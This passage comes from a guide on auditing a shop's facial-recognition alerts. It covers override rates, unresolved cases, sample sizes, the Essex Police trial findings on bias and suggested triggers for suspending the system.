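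Staff should check whether a match was correct using evidence other than the same two photographs, such as a document, a loyalty card in another name or a recording of the original incident. If they can't, they should enter "unresolved", not "correct". The log holds personal data about innocent people, so it needs a date for deleting photographs.

### Reading override rates

The *override rate* is the share of the software's verdicts that operators reject. Managers may be tempted to treat a high rate as disobedience and a low one as carelessness, but the rate alone can't support either conclusion. Here are three guards who each receive the shop's 86 alerts:

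| Guard | Alerts overruled | Right alerts overruled, of 36 | False alerts overruled, of 50 | Accepted alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares faces as well as the study's reviewers | 60% | 12 | 39 or 40 | 70% |
| Rejects 60 percent at random | 60% | 21 or 22 | 30 | 42% |
| Accepts every alert | 0% | 0 | 0 | 42% |

The first two guards have the same override rate, but only the first guard's checks are useful. To see the difference, the manager has to know which overruled alerts were right.

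Agreement is just as misleading at the gate. An officer who waves through everybody the software accepts will always agree with it and nearly always be right, but she won't catch any of the impostors it misses. If two reviewers nearly always agree, they may both be accurate, or one may be copying the other.

A change in the override rate is a useful reason to look further. If guards go from overruling 60 percent of alerts to 30 percent, the software may have improved or the guards may have stopped checking. Seeded cases can show which happened, because their difficulty stays the same. Override rates should be calculated separately for matches and refusals, and for high and low scores, because almost all the cases in a single rate for the gate would be easy acceptances.

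### When nobody learns the truth

The guards' decisions also affect which alerts anyone investigates. When a guard dismisses an alert, the customer goes on shopping and nobody finds out who she was. In the example, the shop's count of mistakes would therefore omit the 12 listed people whom guards wave through.

People whom staff send away cause the opposite problem. If 70 percent of guards' approaches are correct, but half of the innocent customers they approach leave without arguing and the shop records them as correct matches, the log will show that 85 percent were correct. The New Zealand supermarkets' count of confirmed alerts may be too high for the same reason.

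The shop can reduce this error by investigating a random sample of all its alerts, including those that guards dismissed. It should also report how many remain unresolved. If 24 of the 86 alerts prove right, 40 prove wrong and 22 remain unresolved, then between 28 and 53 percent of the alerts were right. Dividing 24 by the 64 resolved alerts gives 38 percent, which is correct only if the unresolved alerts resemble the others. They may not, since an innocent customer has more reason to stay and prove who she is.

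### How many cases are enough

For an expected share p and a margin of error m, the number of independent cases needed for 95 percent confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

If the shop expects 42 percent of its alerts to be right and wants its estimate to be within 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.42 × 0.58 / 0.01, or about 94. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. Groups A and B are the two groups of visitors in the earlier example, which have different false alert rates.

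| What to estimate | Expected | Margin, in points | Cases needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all alerts that are right | 42% | 10 | 94 | 11 days |
| The same | 42% | 5 | 375 | 44 days |
| Share right for group A | 64% | 10 | 89 | 32 days |
| Share right for group B | 31% | 10 | 83 | 14 days |
| False matches that one reviewer accepts | 21% | 10 | 64 | Seeded test |
| True matches that one reviewer accepts | 67% | 10 | 85 | Seeded test |

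The times assume staff resolve every alert. If they resolve a third of them, the 11 days become 33. The shop also needs more alerts if a few regular customers cause many of them.

Testing one reviewer properly takes about 150 pairs of faces, or about two hours at the pace of the volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study. This is worthwhile where one person makes many decisions, since White and colleagues found very large differences in accuracy between passport officers.

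Comparing groups takes many more cases. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept 20 percent of false alerts about group A and 30 percent of those about group B. A test needs about 290 false alerts about each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The shop gets ten about group A in ten days, so collecting 290 would take most of a year. A seeded test with volunteers from both groups could give an answer in weeks.

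The Essex trial shows that even an organised field test may produce few errors to analyse. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the test had 188 volunteers and produced six false identifications, four of them of Black people, who made up 23.8 percent of the observations. If race made no difference, four or more of the six would still be of Black people about 3 percent of the time. That justifies investigating, but six cases are too few to reliably estimate the size of any difference.

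### When to suspend the system

Essex Police had stopped using live face recognition by the end of August 2025, after identifying risks of bias and inaccuracy. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that it was unclear what specifically had prompted the decision. Of two tests published the following March, one by Cambridge researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than people from other groups. The other, by the National Physical Laboratory, found a difference in the same direction between Black and White men, 94 against 86 percent, but it was not statistically significant.

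"Suspend if there is significant bias" is a poor rule because statistical significance depends partly on the number of people tested. An organisation that tested fewer people would be less likely to have to stop. A better rule, written down before the test, states which error rate matters, how large a difference is unacceptable and how many cases the test must include.

These triggers are suggestions for the example shop and not published standards:

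| Trigger | Expected if nothing is wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes the camera, software or threshold | – | Send no alerts to guards until a seeded test is complete |
| Staff remove an innocent customer | None | Stop alerts at that store until a manager finds the cause |
| 70 or more false alerts in ten days | 50 | Stop alerts; check the cameras, list and threshold |
| 30 or fewer alerts from 40 seeded visits by listed volunteers | 36 | Repair the system; tell guards not to rely on it |
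| Reviewers accept 16 or more of 40 seeded false alerts | 8 | Stop approaches until other reviewers take over |

The shop can't suspend the system every time a guard speaks to an innocent customer, because in the example this happens about once a day even when everything works as expected. If that is too often for the shop, it has to change the threshold or the procedure.

If nothing had changed, chance would set off each of the last three triggers about once in 200 tests. Triggers set this high will also miss some real problems. If reviewers began to accept 42 percent of false alerts, twice as many as before, a 40-case test would detect the change only about two times in three. Repeating the test each month gives the shop another chance to notice. A lower trigger would catch the problem sooner but would more often suspend a system that is working properly.

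A named person needs the authority to switch the alerts off without asking the managers who want them on. The procedure should also state which test the system has to pass before anyone switches them back on. If the software is repaired, it also needs new tests with the staff, because they may find its remaining false matches harder to catch.
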